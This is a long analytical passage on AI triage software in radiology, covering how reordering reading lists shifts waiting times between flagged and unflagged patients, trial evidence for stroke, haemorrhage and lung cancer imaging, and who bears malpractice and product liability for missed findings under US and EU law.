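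The threshold for flagging a scan also affects how long patients wait. In a simpler version with software only for blocked arteries, Mastrianni and colleagues lowered the threshold step by step. Patients with blocked arteries gained most when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the scans without a blocked artery. At that threshold, patients with subdural bleeds were delayed by less than 15 minutes. At lower thresholds, patients with blocked arteries gained less, and the delay for patients with subdural bleeds grew to about 50 minutes.

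Nobody has confirmed these delays in a hospital. That would require data on every condition on a reading list and when each scan joined it, which Mastrianni and colleagues found too difficult to obtain. An earlier version of their model, with one product and one disease, agreed with hospital data.

### Strokes and brain haemorrhages

Moving a patient up the reading list is most justified when a brain artery is blocked, because delay destroys brain tissue and doctors can often pull the clot out through a catheter. For every 15 minutes sooner that treatment starts, about 4 in 100 patients end up with less disability, according to pooled trial data cited in *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*.

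*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which four stroke centres in the Houston area switched from usual care to the software one after another, in random order. Among 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes. The trial found no clear difference in how many patients could live independently after 90 days. By the pooled figures, 11 minutes would help about 3 patients in 100, a difference far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

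The software in Houston also sent alerts to the stroke team's phones, so the team could start preparing before the radiologist had finished a report. These alerts take up the team's attention, but they don't push other patients down the reading list. El Rai and colleagues describe another comparison, in which the team learned of a blocked artery 22 minutes sooner and reached the patient's artery 23 minutes sooner. If those figures are typical, nearly all the time saved comes from notifying the team earlier.

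Results for brain haemorrhage are less consistent. The most striking figure in the review by El Rai and colleagues is a fall in median detection time from 512 minutes to 19. It matches the result of Arbabshirani and colleagues (2018), whose software searched head scans that doctors had ordered as routine and moved suspicious ones to the urgent list. There was a lot of time to save because routine scans could wait most of a day.

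*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage et al., 2024) found no such gain. Reports on scans with bleeding took 147 minutes on average without the software and 150 with it. The two studies' results probably differ because the usual waits differ. If a hospital already reads emergency head scans ahead of most other work, a flag cannot move them much further forward. The Chicago study of lung clots fits this explanation because patients clearly gained time during the busy working day but not at night or at weekends.

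### Suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays

Early tests on chest X-rays suggested large time savings for critical cases. *Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging*, a 2024 review, describes one test in which reordering cut the time to a report on these cases from 56 minutes to 11. In another, by Baltruschat and colleagues, the average report time for critical findings fell from 80 minutes to between 35 and 50.

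The second test was a computer simulation. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (2021), by Baltruschat and colleagues, reports the longest waits as well as the averages. For a collapsed lung, the longest wait rose from about 15 hours to more than 21, an increase not visible in the averages, because a patient whom the software missed went to the back of the list and stayed there. Adding a rule that moved any image to the front after a fixed time brought the longest wait down to about 16 hours.

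The largest test in real hospitals is the LungIMPACT trial, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. A commercial product analysed every X-ray, and radiologists and reporting radiographers could always see its marks. On randomly chosen days, the product also flagged X-rays with suspected abnormalities on the reading list so that staff could report them immediately.

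| Median time from X-ray to | Without reordering | With reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Diagnosis of lung cancer | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Reordering the reading list clearly changed only the time to a report, which fell by 13 hours. Chance could explain the differences in time to diagnosis and treatment, and the stage at which doctors found the cancers did not differ significantly. The faster report had little effect when patients then waited days for a scan. England's guidelines recommend a CT scan on the same day as a suspicious X-ray, but only 88 patients had one with reordering and 84 without.

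In an earlier, smaller study by members of the same team, the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In that study, a radiographer reported the X-ray before the patient left and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day. LungIMPACT tested reordering alone and left the rest of the patient's route unchanged. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that services should not use reordering for chest X-rays requested by family doctors.

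Some patients may have waited longer even though the median fell. In the queue model, reordering leaves the average wait unchanged, but the median can fall if some images move far forward and many others move back a little. In the trial, the fastest quarter of reports arrived within 6.6 hours, compared with 15.8, and the slowest quarter took more than 93 hours, compared with 99.

The comparison may also hide some delay. Reports typically took a day or two, so X-rays from days with and without reordering were probably waiting at the same time. A flagged X-ray from Tuesday could overtake unflagged ones from Monday, when reordering was off. This would lengthen the waits in the comparison group and make the 13-hour gain look larger than it was.

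The software classified the X-ray as normal for 55 of the 558 patients who turned out to have lung cancer. Reordering would put these patients behind others. Readers noticed an abnormality in 22 of the 55, and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the software and the reader found an abnormality. The difference could be due to chance, and the figures combine days when reordering was on with days when it was off. Faster reports did not lead to earlier diagnosis for flagged patients, so somewhat slower reports may not have done much harm to unflagged patients.

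### When moving a patient forward is worthwhile

Reordering saves little time when the queue is short. The table repeats the single-reader example, with 10% of images flagged, for a quieter and a busier department.

| Radiologist busy | In order of arrival | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 4.3 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| 80% of the time | 40 minutes | 8.7 minutes | 43.5 minutes |
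| 95% of the time | 190 minutes | 10.5 minutes | 210 minutes |

Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024) likewise found, in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, that triage software saves the most time in busy, short-staffed departments. Unflagged patients also lose the most time in those departments, 20 minutes each in the last row.

The software must also raise few false alarms, but the product in LungIMPACT raised many. Experts who reviewed disagreements between the software and the reports judged 11,284 of its "opacity" findings (possible shadows on the lung) to be false. These false alarms, from just one type of finding, were equivalent to 12% of all the X-rays in the trial. Readers said they could dismiss most false alarms quickly, but by then the flagged X-ray has already moved ahead of another patient's.

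Finally, somebody has to be able to act on the earlier result. *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare* (Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2024) examined this through interviews with 15 clinical staff at a UK hospital about feeding tubes that are passed through the nose into the stomach. Staff often check the tube's position with a chest X-ray. Feeding a patient through a tube that ends in a lung can be fatal, so these X-rays seem an obvious candidate for reordering by software that spots misplaced tubes.

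The interviews showed that the value of reordering would depend on the ward. Intensive care doctors check the X-ray themselves and seldom wait for the official report, so moving the image up the radiology list would change little. Junior doctors on the stroke ward may not check the X-ray themselves and often depend on the report. Reordering could help their patients during the day, but at night there may be nobody to read even the first image on the list. Several staff preferred sending an alert to the ward. The radiographer who takes the X-ray often notices a misplaced tube immediately, when a nurse can still correct it before feeding starts.

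Staff who report many kinds of scan also have to compare the urgency of different conditions. A reporting radiographer asked how a list should rank a misplaced tube against a brain bleed or a collapsed lung: "what trumps what in a worklist?" Several products that each detect one condition cannot provide that ranking, so the hospital has to set the order itself.

The same radiographer said of triage that "it just reallocates existing capacity because you still have to report everything". The queue example supports this. If the radiologist needed nine minutes per image instead of ten, the average wait would fall from 40 minutes to 23 without making anyone wait longer. The 4% slowdown that Agarwal and colleagues measured among radiologists using an algorithm would raise the average wait in the example to more than 51 minutes, and unflagged patients would wait 56. If checking flags slows radiologists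 down, as Curtis Langlotz warns it can, unflagged patients are therefore affected most.

Software that drafts reports can add capacity. In Singapore, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) combined drafted reports with a reordered reading list in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival and without software. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays again in the software's order and with its drafts. The median time to read and report an X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds.

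| Software's category | Average time from start of session to report, without software | With reordering and drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 711 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Normal | 826 minutes | 88 minutes |

Even normal X-rays got earlier reports, which reordering alone could not have achieved. The size of the gain is doubtful, because an average of 826 minutes is longer than a working day and probably includes interruptions. The radiologists had also seen every X-ray before. In the second session they spent a median of only 12 seconds on normal ones, which leaves little time to look for anything the draft omits.

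### When a delay amounts to a decision

Reordering that makes a patient wait 43.5 minutes instead of 40 is rightly called assistance, because it does not meaningfully decide the patient's care. The radiologist's report still arrives in time for doctors to act on it, and her judgement still determines what happens next.

That changes if the report arrives too late to affect treatment. At the hospital that Thieme and colleagues studied, the target for reporting urgent inpatient X-rays was 12 hours, but reports could take more than a week. By then staff had usually fed the patient or replaced the tube. One person who reports X-rays there wondered whether there was any point in reporting an image three days after the ward had begun using the tube. If software moved X-rays of apparently well-placed tubes to the back of such a list, a radiologist or radiographer would still sign every report, but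 the effect on those patients would be close to that of clearing their X-rays.

How long a scan can safely wait depends on the condition. Twenty extra minutes could matter for a bleed around the brain, whereas 13 hours made no measurable difference to patients with suspected lung cancer. A single waiting limit for a whole department would therefore be too loose for some patients and needlessly strict for others.

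The risk to unflagged patients is greatest where images arrive faster than staff can read them. Suppose a department receives 100 X-rays each working day and can read 95. After 60 days it has a backlog of 300. If it reads in order of arrival, every new patient waits about three working days, and doctors will complain. If software flags 30 X-rays a day and staff read those at once, they have time for only 65 of the other 70. The backlog is still 300, but it is now made up entirely of unflagged patients, who each wait between four and five days. Reordering can also hide the shortage that makes it harmful, because managers who look only at urgent cases will see them read promptly.

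A hospital can guard against this by recording how long unflagged images wait, with a separate check on unflagged patients who turned out to need urgent care. It can also move any image to the front once it has waited a set time, a rule that Baltruschat and colleagues tested. In the overloaded department, though, more and more images would reach the limit and join the flagged ones at the front, until the list was almost back in order of arrival. The department would then have to find more readers, safely spend less time on each image, or take fewer X-rays.

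## Who is held responsible for a missed finding

How a service divides the reading between software and clinicians affects whom patients can sue if they are harmed because software ranked them low or labelled them normal. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that a patient in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that a doctor owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby injured her. An American jury hears experts hired by each side, while a German court usually relies on an independent expert it appoints.

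A missed cancer does not by itself prove a breach of duty, because careful radiologists miss some too. This is hard to argue once everyone knows where the tumour is. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors who can see an abnormality themselves are reluctant to excuse a trained reader for missing it.

### One missed cancer under four designs

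Suppose a woman's screening mammogram comes back normal. Eighteen months later she has breast cancer that has spread to her lymph nodes, and doctors looking back at the mammogram can see the tumour.

| What happened | Likely defendants | Ground | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reader overruled a correct flag | The radiologist and his employer | Careless reading | Ordinary malpractice law applies, but the weight of the flag as evidence is unsettled | National malpractice law applies, with the same uncertainty |
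| The reader accepted a wrong "normal" label | The same, and the manufacturer | Careless reading; defective software | Fairly settled for the radiologist, unsettled for the manufacturer | Fairly settled for the radiologist; new rules help claims against the manufacturer |
| The programme had removed the second reader | The same, and the screening programme | Also an unsafe decision to drop a reading | A weak claim against the programme, because one reader is the norm | Stronger where national rules require two readers, unsettled elsewhere |
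| No person read the image | The hospital or programme, and the manufacturer | Unlawful or unsafe use; defective software | Clearing mammograms breaches federal law, but liability for the harm is unsettled | Depends on national rules and is unsettled |

If the radiologist overruled a correct flag, the manufacturer has an easy defence, because its software found the cancer. The radiologist's defence depends on why he rejected the flag. If he recorded his reason, as the arbiters in the GEMINI study did, the note could help persuade a court that he considered the flag properly. His employer may also be at fault if it gave him too little time. A licensing authority could discipline him, although one reasonable misjudgement would rarely justify that.

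In *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues (2024) assign responsibility for an incorrect AI recommendation, such as a wrong "normal" label, to the people who trained or programmed the system, possibly together with the organisation that bought it. They hold the doctor, the healthcare facility or both responsible for automation bias. The woman's case fits both descriptions, because the software was wrong and the radiologist accepted its result. According to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*, radiologists are responsible for their interpretations whether or not they rely on AI. An American manufacturer can also argue that the FDA authorised its product for use with a reader, who was supposed to catch such errors.

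If the programme had removed the second reader, the woman could argue that this decision harmed her. In Germany, she could also argue that it broke the screening directive, which requires two doctors to read each mammogram. She would still have to prove that a second reader would have made a difference. If readers find only half of the cancers in images like hers, the chance that a second reader would have changed the outcome is at most 50%, because an arbiter might have overruled that reader. Even 50% falls just short of "more likely than not", the usual American test. Courts in France and some American states compensate patients for losing a chance of a better outcome. German courts can shift the burden of proof to the doctor or hospital after a gross error.

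When software clears an image and no radiologist reads it, the patient's claim has to concern the system rather than a careless reading. She could argue that the hospital chose the wrong threshold, ignored signs that the software's performance had drifted, or used it on patients it was not meant for. A medical director who approved the arrangement could face disciplinary proceedings for the same reasons.

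An American patient's claim against the manufacturer could become weaker if the FDA ever gave full premarket approval to software that clears images, and the patient could be left with only the hospital to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices approved this way. It had earlier left much more room for such claims about devices cleared through the less strict 510(k) procedure.

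### What mock jurors thought about disagreeing with software

Michael Bernstein, who also ran the pilot study on deleting rejected AI results, tested how potential jurors would judge a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, which appeared in *NEJM AI*. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 1,334 adults took part. They read about a patient suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or chest abnormality. The descriptions varied in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether they included its error rate. The results below are for the brain bleed.

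| What participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Participants were much more likely to blame the radiologist for rejecting a correct flag from the software. Agreeing with the software did little by itself to protect the radiologist from blame, since the difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance. Information about the software's error rate protected the radiologist more.

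Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as "magic", and that knowing it makes errors gives them more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. That may explain why participants were also more lenient toward a radiologist who rejected a flag when they knew how often flags were false. It does not explain the drop from 50% to 33%, because in that version the radiologist had agreed with the AI. Participants may instead have taken a low error rate as a sign that this bleed was unusually hard to see.

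In March 2026 the team published a second experiment in *Nature Health*. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a blood-thinning drug, and the missed bleed caused irreversible brain damage.

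All 282 participants read this story in one of two versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist judged the scan without AI and then looked again with the flag. Of the 142 participants who read the single-look version, 106 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had breached the duty of care, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read the two-look version. The uncertainty range for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. The experiment cannot show whether participants valued the second look or the independent first opinion, a limitation noted in the preprint.

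Participants made these judgements after reading a short description, whereas jurors hear witnesses and discuss the case together. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also notes that most malpractice cases settle out of court. The findings could still influence settlements, because lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

### The incentive to accept a doubtful flag

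These experiments suggest that a radiologist has a legal reason to accept a flag even when it is probably wrong. Suppose the software flags 100 mammograms that she would otherwise clear, and 2 of the women have cancer. If she accepts all 100 flags, she recalls 98 women unnecessarily, but few of them would have grounds to sue. If she rejects all 100, the 2 women with cancer may sue, and the software's flags will be evidence against her.

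Even without software, a missed cancer is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary recall. A stored flag makes this imbalance worse. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He added that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, while everyone shares the expense. A hospital that relies on radiologists to dismiss false alarms may therefore get less help than their unaided accuracy suggests.

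If real jurors react like the participants, having the radiologist record an opinion before seeing the software's result would reduce this pressure. But a second look can take time that the software was meant to save, and nobody knows whether it would protect a radiologist when the software also misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

German doctors may react similarly, although German courts do not use juries in these cases. Tacconelli and colleagues analysed the responses of 1,202 American adults and 248 German doctors to a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. In the story, an AI system recommended either the standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, her doctor accepted or rejected its advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

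| Dose the patient received | American adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI recommended | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI recommended | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The same dose got a higher rating when the AI had recommended it, although among the German doctors the difference was statistically clear only for the nonstandard dose. The German doctors' ratings matter because German courts rely on doctors as expert witnesses. But the German sample came from four academic hospitals, and choosing a dose is different from reading an image. The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

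### The EU's new product liability rules

The woman's claim against a manufacturer will soon be easier to bring in the EU. Under the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), manufacturers of defective products owe compensation whether or not they were careless, and the definition of a product now expressly includes software and AI. The directive updates rules from 1985. Covington (2025), a law firm that revised its summary in August 2026, lists several changes that matter for triage software:

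- A manufacturer can be liable for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the product, including those caused by missing software updates.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.
- A court may presume that a defect caused the injury if the injury is typical of that defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that the patient shows they are likely.

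The patient's claim still requires a defect, which means the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. One missed cancer may not be enough, because no software finds every cancer. In the larger invented screening programme, the software cleared 20 women with cancer before a new scanner arrived and 60 afterwards. The increase looks like a defect, but a woman among the 60 cannot show that the software would not have cleared her with the old scanner, since it would have missed 20 of them anyway. Her chance of being one of the extra 40 is two in three. In a country that demands near certainty, she might lose under ordinary rules of proof, but the directive's presumptions could let her succeed unless the manufacturer proved otherwise.

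A radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient under the directive. The patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. This weakens the manufacturer's argument that a reader should have caught the error. It also matters who controls the software after the sale. Vara's monitoring system sets the threshold at each screening site, so Vara would find it harder than a company whose customers choose their own thresholds to blame a site for a bad one.

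The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction to the text moved the start date one day earlier. Software that a hospital already uses generally stays under the old rules, although the directive's preamble treats a substantial update as a new product. Manufacturers and patients will probably argue about which updates are substantial. The developer of the software used in PRAIM changed its models three times during that study.

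Each country must also write the directive into its own law, and many are late. Reed Smith reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, while twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in the week of 8 October, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot normally rely on the directive itself against a private company, but the court would have to interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

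National laws will differ even after that. Most of the bills that Covington reviewed keep a defence for manufacturers who could not have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. A manufacturer would struggle to use this defence for a fault that appeared with a new scanner, because developers know that scanner changes can affect their software.

The directive does not cover a hospital's careless decision to remove a reader. A separate AI liability directive, proposed in 2022, would have made it easier to prove a causal link in fault-based claims, including some against organisations that use AI. The European Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, according to *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026).

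AI liability returned to the European Parliament in October 2026, when Socialist and Green members called for new rules and centre-right members opposed more regulation. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The revised product rules already provide much of that manufacturer liability, but they leave a larger gap where the software works as intended and a hospital uses it badly.

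### Developers who accept liability and contracts that return it

Some developers have agreed to take responsibility for their software's mistakes. In 2019 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for misdiagnoses and carry insurance. The company behind IDx-DR has accepted liability for errors its product makes when clinics use it as directed. A manufacturer that expects to pay for errors has a reason to measure them and to refuse customers who would use its product unsafely.

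The words "as directed" limit that promise considerably. Vara's certificate covers women in organised screening, so a similar promise from Vara might not protect a hospital that used the software on a woman with a lump. It might also exclude poor images, an outdated version or a threshold that the hospital had changed. A hospital would need to know how each exclusion works before it told patients that the manufacturer was responsible.

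Contracts can also move the cost back to the hospital. In *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause* (2009), Ross Koppel and David Kreda found that contracts for electronic health records could protect vendors from liability even when their products had contributed to a patient's injury. Other contracts limit what the vendor pays. If a court awards a patient $500,000 and the contract caps the vendor's share at a yearly licence fee of $100,000, the hospital must pay the other $400,000, however faulty the software was.

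Under the new EU directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured patient. It may still be able to recover the money from the hospital afterwards, so the contract can determine who finally pays. Reed Smith advises companies to check clauses on indemnity, insurance, software updates and access to the information they would need to defend a claim, and hospitals have the same reasons to check them. A hospital that agrees to bear the cost of errors but cannot see error rates or change the threshold is in much the same position as the radiologist in Elish's moral crumple zone.

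### Whether responsibility should stay with clinicians

Zimmer (2025), in *Defining Role*, describes the American radiologist as legally responsible for identifying the software's mistakes. Many people conclude that clinicians should have the final say because the law already holds them responsible. In the same article, Judy Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, says of tasks other than reading images that responsibility tends to fall on a person because a person is always involved. Her remark accurately describes current practice, but it would be circular as an argument for keeping a human in the loop, since it already assumes that a human is involved.

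The premise also overstates what the law does. A radiologist who reads carefully and still misses a faint tumour may not be liable, while a hospital can be liable for understaffing and a manufacturer for a defect. The ACR-SIIM practice parameter gives responsibility to practices as well as physicians. Radiologists also disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

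Even where the law holds the radiologist liable for a label she had 18 seconds to check, it does not give her control or more time. If liability is meant to make patients safer, it should reach whoever could reasonably have prevented the error. That may be the manager who set the pace if the reading was hurried, and it is usually the manufacturer if an update was bad. Legislators can change the rules to reach these people and companies, as the EU has just done for defective software.

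Defenders of clinicians' liability can make a stronger argument on practical grounds than by citing existing law. A patient can usually find out who signed her report, and the radiologist has a licence that an authority can suspend and insurance that can pay a large claim. American radiology malpractice payments averaged $344,197 in cases from 2010 to 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs*. A young software company might be bankrupt by the time a missed cancer comes to light, and a patient could spend years arguing with several companies about whose component failed.

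This is a good reason not to remove the radiologist's liability before something equally dependable replaces it. But a radiologist's insurer pays only if the patient can establish a valid claim, and the radiologist's signature does not give her one if the reading was careful. Lawmakers can also require other defendants to be easy to find and able to pay. EU device law already requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for their potential liability. A country that allowed clearing could require each screening programme to have a named, licensed director and to compensate patients first, then recover the money from the manufacturer. The patient could then bring her claim to one place without having to work out whether the software, the threshold or the lack of a reader had caused her injury.
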